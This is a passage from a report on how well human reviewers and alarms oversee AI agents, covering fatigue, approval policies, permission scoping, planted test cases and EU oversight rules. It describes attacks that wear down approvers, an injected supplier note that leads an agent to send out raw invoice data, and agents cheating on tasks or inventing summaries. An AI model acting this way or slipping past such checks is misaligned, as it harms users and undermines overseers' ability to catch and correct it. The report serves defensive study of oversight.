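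The experts were simulated. Every image tired them equally, and a tired expert was as likely to err on an easy image as on a hard one. Zhang and colleagues also based a simulated expert on a curve from a published study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cancers that radiologists recognised fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but the images in this check showed colon tissue rather than mammograms.

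In that published curve, the radiologists' detection rate fell by 12 points over 100 readings, whereas Turan assumes a fall of 80 points over 40 cases. The radiologists' relative drop was about 15%, less than the 22% that would cancel the benefit of the lower threshold in the earlier example. The relative drop for Anthropic's testers was about 70%, though careless people may have been more common among those who saw many prompts. Because these estimates differ so much, the best threshold for one kind of review may be a poor choice for another.

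A system could track the reviewer's performance instead of assuming it follows a set curve. The method in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to send the next case, so it can adjust when someone tires in the morning and recovers after lunch. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. They also found nine people in a public image-labelling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than ten points in the second half of their session, even though they had passed the dataset's attention checks.

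The method did better than standard learning to defer in tests with simulated experts, some of which were based on the real labellers' curves. But it needs feedback soon afterwards on whether the reviewer was right, and this is often missing for approval prompts. For example, if a programmer allows a command that quietly copies a login key, the system may record the approval as correct.

All of these methods assign each case to either the model or a person. FALCON may let the model decide a hard case late in the day because the expert is exhausted, which is reasonable if a mistake means a mislabelled photograph. When an agent proposes a change to a live payment system, an organisation can also hold the change until a rested reviewer is available.

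### Which prompts to keep

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) simulated a choice closer to the one designers of agents face. It studied step-up authorisation, in which a system asks for extra approval only before risky actions, as a bank does before an unusual payment. In the simulation, an agent under an attacker's control worked through sessions of ten tasks, and each approval request made the approver more likely to accept the next one.

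With the central fatigue setting, an attack succeeded in 62% of sessions if the system never asked for approval, 35% if it asked about everything, and 31% if it asked only about amounts of money and new payees. Under this narrower policy, the attack succeeded in 25% of sessions through actions that were allowed without a prompt, and in only about 6% despite a prompt. The policy almost stopped the attacker from wearing down the approver, but it opened another route that worked nearly as well.

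The four-point advantage over asking about everything is small, and the ranking of the policies changed with the fatigue settings. Kodathala and colleagues had no human data for choosing between those settings. They conclude that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. Yan's small experiment with people doesn't settle the question either.

The same paper tests limits on how many requests an agent can make. In simulation, the limits cut the success rate of a flood of requests from 100% to between 45% and 60%. The attacker had fewer attempts, but each one still had some chance of getting past an imperfect approver.

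### Alarm limits in process plants

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations have had numerical targets for alarms for more than 25 years. A British association of industrial equipment users first published the best-known guideline, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation published its standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009.

EEMUA recommends an average of no more than 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, and a peak of no more than ten in ten minutes, according to a briefing note from the Energy Institute (2011), a professional body. Actual averages in the note range from 900 to 2,000 a day depending on the industry, 6 to 14 times the recommendation. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), drawing on both documents, defines an alarm flood as a rate higher than the operator can manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate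 drops below five in ten minutes. Operators at Milford Haven faced about 250 alarms in ten minutes.

These figures are based on how many alarms an operator can take in and act on. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says responding to an alarm generally takes five to ten minutes, so alarms that arrive faster than that pile up. The target of one alarm every ten minutes keeps an operator busy half the time if each response takes five minutes, and all the time if each takes ten. A peak of ten alarms brings 50 to 100 minutes of work unless several have the same cause. Emerson, which sells control systems, gives a looser example, in which the target is fewer than 288 alarms a day for each operator and more than 432 calls for corrective action.

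Wilde Analysis' *EEMUA Publications* describes much of the guidance as generic and usable in other sectors "with appropriate interpretation". For AI review, response time needs the most reinterpretation. Over an eight-hour shift, the 57 daily alerts in the earlier example come to about 1.2 every ten minutes, slightly above EEMUA's average. The 509 alerts come to about 10.6, which a plant would class as an all-day flood. But if a check takes one minute, the 57 alerts take less than an hour, whereas 57 plant alarms would take nearly five hours even at five minutes each. The plant limit would be too strict for quick checks and far too lax for curl's vulnerability reports.

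An organisation can borrow the method rather than the number, by timing how long a careful check takes and keeping the rate of cases well below what that allows. The advice on priorities carries over more easily because it doesn't depend on response time. According to the control-system maker ABB, EEMUA recommends that 5% of alarms be high priority, 15% medium and the rest low. At curl, by contrast, all the reports were labelled critical.

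A limit on the alert rate doesn't ensure that reviewers take alerts seriously. An analyst who gets one alert every ten minutes has time to read them all, but may stop believing them if 99 in 100 are false. A low count also doesn't show that the right alerts remain. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. An AI company could quickly meet the same target by raising its alert threshold, even if this removed the alerts about real problems.

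## Designing and testing human review, and what the rules require

A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. Designers can change what reviewers see, which decisions reach them and what they have to do before approving. To find out whether a change helps, an organisation has to test its reviewers and alarms with cases whose right answer it already knows.

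### What current products ask of users

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers 59 academic papers, 26 security plugins and 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products had approval prompts. The paper sorts methods for keeping an agent within its user's wishes into five groups.

| Method | What the user does | Products, of 21 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
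| Scope settings | Sets the folders, services or networks the agent can reach | 16 | Each "always allow" widens the limits, and little narrows them again |
| Approval prompts | Allows or refuses single actions | 15 | Users start approving by habit |
| Policy rules | Writes down what the agent may and may not do | 14 | Formal rules are hard to write, and the agent may ignore plain-language ones |
| Trust labels | Marks which sources of data to trust | 0 | Few users think about data in this way |
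| Intent anchoring | Nothing, because a model compares each action with the user's request | 0 | Users can't see the check or tell why it blocked something |

Many products let users write rules in plain English in a file that the agent reads. The review compares this to asking the agent to promise to behave, because it relies on the agent to interpret and obey the rules. Software can generate stricter rules automatically, but one such system missed nearly 30% of the necessary rules.

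The review argues that people must stay involved because only they know what they want. This is convincing for the programmer's log deletion, where no model can infer from the request whether anyone needs the folder. The review also treats the popularity of approval prompts as evidence that they are reliable. This argument is weaker, because prompts are also easy to build and make the user responsible for the outcome. The zero for intent anchoring is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's auto mode, described by Anthropic in March 2026, which compares the agent's actions with the user's messages.

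### Approving a plan

Some agents ask the user to approve a plan at the start instead of approving each step. For the disk space problem, the plan might be to list the largest folders, delete old logs and check how much space is free. The programmer could reply that the agent must keep the payment records. The programmer is more likely to think of this while planning the job than while answering the tenth prompt in a row.

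Claude Code users reject many plans, but they may be rejecting clumsy methods while overlooking dangerous ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Agents often change course when they find something unexpected, so the commands they run may not match the approved plan.

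A harness could compare each command with the plan and ask the reviewer again if the agent departs from it. This works only if the plan is specific. Software can check "delete files ending in .log that are more than 90 days old", but it would need another model to judge whether a command fits "delete old logs".

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes at once. The user can see how the changes fit together and gets one request instead of many. But batch review is safe only for changes that the user can undo, so it suits edits to a project's files much better than emails or deletions.

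### Permissions with a limited scope

A user who clicks "always allow" for a tool usually allows everything the tool can do. An agent with permission to search files can search the sales folder today and the user's home folder tomorrow. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built ConLeash, a system that attaches limits to each permission. It sits between an agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents access to outside services.

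ConLeash describes each request by four features: where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. An earlier permission covers a new request only if the request stays within its limits on all four. If no permission covers the request, ConLeash offers the user narrower or broader permissions, such as one file or the whole sales folder, and turns the answer into a rule. If the user allows reading the whole sales folder, the agent can search there again without asking, but searching the home folder or deleting a file triggers a new prompt.

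Users can also set bans in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending outsiders any files from outside the project. ConLeash converts a ban into a formal rule that no later permission can override. It also tracks where data came from, so an agent can't evade the ban by compressing a file before sending it.

On 984 recorded task traces, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless requests without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permissions. In 50 real agent sessions with 1,435 requests, it caught 278 of the 291 that exceeded the user's permissions. If each request it caught led to a prompt, the user would see an average of five or six prompts in a session of about 29 requests, plus any false alarms. That is far fewer than one prompt per request, but the user still has to answer them correctly.

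Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred ConLeash. They granted lasting permissions with limits under ConLeash 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones under ordinary prompts. This suggests that people will choose narrow permissions if a prompt offers them, which is encouraging given how many Claude Code users have written very broad rules. But these results don't measure whether participants refused dangerous requests.

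Limits on location and type of action also don't reflect the value of a folder's contents. Permission to delete files in `/srv/shop/logs` would cover both worthless debugging output and the only record of last week's payments.

### Showing the consequence of an action

An action can look harmless by itself but complete something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice records into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the approval prompt doesn't show what the file contains.

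Hossain and colleagues designed an interface that repeats the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and states its combined effect. In the example, it would state that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The interface doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the restriction.

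They tested it on 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the interface showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
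| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The benefit of organising those facts by consequence is less certain. After adjusting for other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimated that organising them this way cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range was from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people made 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each interface.

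In ordinary work, where few requests are dangerous, stopping each additional one would also take more review time and more refusals of harmless requests. If 10 requests in 1,000 were dangerous and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, the new interface would stop about three more dangerous requests than the short description would. Reviewers would also refuse about 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours. That may be worthwhile for payments or customer data, but probably not for edits to a draft. People who rarely see a dangerous request may also read the extra information less carefully than these volunteers did.

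The consequence statement is useful only if the software behind it is right. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and marked the other 6 as having too little evidence for a decision. A reviewer who trusts the statement may be less likely to catch a missed violation than one who reads the log. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this by showing people statements that are deliberately wrong.

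### Requiring a reason before approval

Making approval harder is another way to make reviewers think. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to answer a question such as what assumption their approval depends on. Recording a view first should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It also gives others a record to check.

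Such a requirement can fail if the form accepts any answer, because busy reviewers soon learn which answer is quickest. It failed with the drug allergy alerts in Alabama, where doctors picked meaningless reasons.

A question with a checkable answer would be harder to dismiss. Before deleting the logs, the programmer might have to enter the date of the last backup, which the software would compare with the real date. At 20 seconds per answer, this would add 19 minutes a day for the 57 alerts in the earlier example and nearly three hours for the 509. Mitchell and colleagues therefore reserve such questions for high-stakes moments. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so users may turn the questions off if they can.

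### Rotation and practice without AI

Breaks and rotation help if reviewers get worse during a shift, as Mackworth's observers did. But that kind of decline explained few of the wrong approvals in Anthropic's tester study, so bringing in fresh testers every 20 minutes would not have prevented most of them.

A team also loses knowledge when it rotates its reviewers. A new reviewer doesn't know that the agent tried to open the payments folder an hour ago. At OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 2026 incident similarly didn't know about the message board that other staff had seen. A team that rotates reviewers needs a good handover, which also takes time.

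Someone who only approves an agent's code may gradually forget how to write it, and then miss errors in it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task themselves, without AI. Half a day of practice a week would take up a tenth of each reviewer's working time. This probably helps, but the studies of approval prompts described so far did not test it, so we don't know how much practice is enough.

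### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further than most critics of approval prompts, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who supervise AI gradually lose the skills they need to do it. They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called this an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is badly prepared when the system fails.

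Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. Developers can use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that leave out detail. Later users would then have less to examine and would approve even more readily.

Some evidence supports the underlying claim about skill. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which AI systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, these people were less able to spot even obvious errors. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. But writing essays is very different from reviewing an agent's commands,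 and brain measurements don't show how many dangerous commands a person would miss.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines, but experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agents more often than new users do, so people do seem to adapt somewhat.

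Others think better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can fix shifts that are too long or reviewers who don't understand the work. Hossain and colleagues' results fit this mixed view. The best interface cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

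A more radical objection is that well-aligned AI will make human review unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that developers train models partly on human ratings, which are unreliable if people prefer fluent and agreeable answers. This answer is good for now, but it is weaker against the view that automated checks should replace most human review, because auto mode's check stopped far more of the dangerous commands in the tester study than people did. Still, a person may have information that the check lacks, such as what the log folder contains.

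### Planted test cases for reviewers

A planted test case is a known harmful case that testers put in the review queue without letting it do any damage. Evans and colleagues did this with old mammograms, and Anthropic did it with altered permission prompts. Because the testers know the right answer, they can distinguish a careful reviewer who approves safe requests from one who approves everything.

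Measuring a reviewer's detection rate well takes many planted cases. If a reviewer catches 9 of 10, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. Measuring a rate of about 80% to within ten points takes roughly 60 cases, or about three months at one per working day. A team can reach 60 sooner by combining everyone's results, but the average may look fine even if one person misses most of their cases.

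Mitchell and colleagues call planted cases canaries and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break disrupts little work. Disciplining someone for one miss would make less sense, because a reviewer who catches 90% of planted cases can still be expected to miss about six in 60.

Planting ten cases a day would also raise the share of dangerous cases in the 509-alert queue from 1.8% to 3.7%. That may help reviewers, since people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common. But if the organisation later stops planting cases, it can't assume that the measured detection rate will hold.

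The results apply only to dangers the test writer thought of. If the planted commands are cruder than an agent's real mistakes, reviewers will look better than they are. Reviewers could also score 100% by refusing everything, so the organisation needs to count how many safe requests they refuse, as Hossain and colleagues did.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to optimise it. Reviewers under pressure to catch planted cases may learn what those cases look like and neglect the rest. They may also mistake a real emergency for a test. Telling reviewers straight after each decision whether the case was planted would at least keep them from wondering for the rest of the shift.

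An organisation can test agents in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving an agent an impossible task, such as summarising a deleted file, and checking whether it reports the problem or invents a summary. This shows whether the agent raises a warning at all, which testing the reviewer cannot show.

### Test signals for the alarm

A reviewer can pass every test while the alarm is broken. To check the alarm, the organisation can regularly create a harmless event that should set it off. This gives much stronger evidence than months without an alert, because a test event that gets no response would show almost conclusively, the same day, that the alarm is broken.

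A person or program has to notice when a test gets no response. The simplest arrangement is a separate program that raises its own alarm if it doesn't receive a signal at a fixed interval. FirstEnergy's operators took nearly an hour and a half to realise that their alarm software had stopped. If the software had been tested every ten minutes, with a separate program checking for the response, they could have found out within about a quarter of an hour.

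The test has to start where a real case would. If staff only check that the pager works, they won't learn whether the detector is connected to it. If OpenAI had staged a harmless violation during its hacking tests in July 2026, it would probably have raised no alert, because the company's monitoring didn't cover those tests. Staff could then have discovered the gap before the attack on Hugging Face.

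Testing each stage separately can make a review system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a warning has to pass through a detector, a filter, a queue, a reviewer and a person who acts on the decision, and that each stage works 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, only 77% of warnings get through all five. A full test should therefore end with the action, such as an on-call engineer pausing a dummy agent.

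Each kind of alert needs its own test signals, because a rule that mutes one kind may leave the others untouched. Most of these signals can go to software that records their arrival and then discards them, so that the tests don't add much to the alerts that people must review.

### A second way to report

An organisation also needs a way for staff, outsiders or the agents themselves to report problems that no detector recognises, because test signals can't help with those. In the ImpossibleBench experiment, GPT-5 cheated far less often when it had an explicit way to flag a task for a person.

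The second route should lead to different people. If the monitor and the staff reporting form both go to one overloaded analyst, the analyst may miss both messages. The recipients also need to investigate a report even when the main system shows no alarm. FirstEnergy's operators, for example, received a warning by phone but no matching alarm.

A second reporting route can help measure how much the first one catches. Suppose that in one year a monitor reports 30 real problems and staff separately report 10, of which the monitor had caught 6. That suggests the monitor catches about 60% of real problems, so there were probably about 50. The organisation knows of 34, which leaves about 16 that nobody reported. This estimate assumes that the two routes miss problems independently. If some problems are hard for both to notice, the true number is higher.

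The evidence for a second route comes mostly from incidents like these rather than experiments. A second route also brings in false reports, as curl's maintainers found when they invited the public to submit reports.

### Random checks of closed cases

Filters and reviewers close most cases, and an organisation can re-examine a random sample of the closed ones. This can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to test for. However, when misses are rare, a small sample can contain none of them and make a poor filter look perfect.

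If a share *p* of the closed cases are misses, the probability that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. So someone who checks *n* cases and finds no misses can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Closed cases checked, with no miss found | 95% upper bound on misses per 100,000 | Time at one minute per case |
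|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 100 | 50 hours |
| 17,600 | 17 | 293 hours |

In the earlier example, agents sent auto mode's filter 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous, and it let 17 of those through. A filter that stopped nothing would have let through all 100. A clean sample of 300 is therefore no evidence that the filter stops anything, and a clean sample of 3,000 is barely enough to count as evidence. Ruling out a rate of 17 or more missed dangerous actions per 100,000 takes about 17,600 clean cases, or nearly 37 eight-hour shifts of review.

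Even that is optimistic. If the true rate is exactly 17 in 100,000, a sample of 17,600 will contain three misses on average and will contain none only 5% of the time. The calculation also holds only if the checker recognises every miss. If the checker catches 70% of them, like the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' clinic, the sample must be about 25,000. If the checker does no better than Anthropic's testers, it must be about 129,000, which is more than the total number of actions in the example.

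Checks find many more mistakes if they focus on where mistakes are most likely. Suppose 12 of the 17 misses are among the 2,000 allowed actions that the filter rated most suspicious. A random sample of 500 from those 2,000 would contain three misses on average. The other five misses would be among the remaining 97,500 or so allowed actions, so the organisation should still check a few of those at random. A focused sample alone can't show how many misses there are.

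### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed binding rules on human oversight considered here. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some AI in regulated products and AI for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some uses in biometric identification and the administration of justice. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside these categories, so the rules wouldn't cover the programmer's approval prompt.

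The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

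For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities can be exempt where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Two separate checks should catch more errors than one, but the gain shrinks if the same blurred photograph misleads both people.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the authorities.

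These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the timetable, did not amend Articles 14 or 26, but it softened a general duty to train staff about AI, so companies no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. It also lets the Commission limit requirements such as Article 14 for products covered by other EU safety laws that give at least as much protection.

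### Whether any rule requires proof

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch problems. The articles don't set a minimum detection rate, require organisations to plant test cases or limit how many cases one person may review. A company could provide a stop button, train its staff and keep its logs while its reviewers approved nearly everything without reading it.

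A regulator could still argue that a system isn't "effectively overseen" if nobody has checked whether the oversight works. The duty to give reviewers "necessary support" might include giving them enough time to do the job. Both readings are plausible, but companies can't be sure that regulators or courts will adopt them. Before the delay, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, advised smaller companies to prepare evidence of how each system is used, monitored and logged, and how problems are escalated. Such records describe the procedure but don't show how often the reviewer is right.

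The Act's treatment of automation bias has the same gap. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act, by focusing on the companies that supply AI, doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

The amending law requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027 for the plans that companies use to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission could use the template to ask how reviewers performed on planted cases, though the law does not require it to.

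Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, describes Singapore's guidance for financial institutions that use AI agents in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. The Monetary Authority of Singapore urges institutions to match their controls to the risk, and its Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework gives more detailed advice on authorising agents' actions, recording them and escalating them to people. Pan doesn't mention a requirement to measure whether reviewers catch errors, but suggests that banks should measure this themselves.

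Spatola finds that current US policy covers whether a person can intervene before a final decision, but not whether that person is in a position to examine it properly. He wants public agencies to test whether staff can still detect an AI system's failures after using it repeatedly. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues list failures to guard against, including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene, but they deliberately make no policy recommendations.

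Pan's argument for measurement is partly about money. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for using the AI model. If half of those reviews were useless, the bank could cut the agent's total variable running costs by more than a third. MongoDB sells to companies that build such systems, and one agent at one bank may not be typical. Pan also accepts that a checkpoint that rarely catches anything may still be necessary for accountability.

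Measuring how often reviewers miss problems takes time, and how much depends heavily on the method. Reviewing sixty planted cases at a minute each takes an hour, though somebody also has to write realistic cases and keep replacing them. Proving a very low miss rate by random checks could take hundreds of hours. Most large organisations could therefore meet a legal duty to plant test cases, but a small company may have only one person who could both write the cases and review them. If the law set a pass mark, companies would have a reason to plant easy cases.
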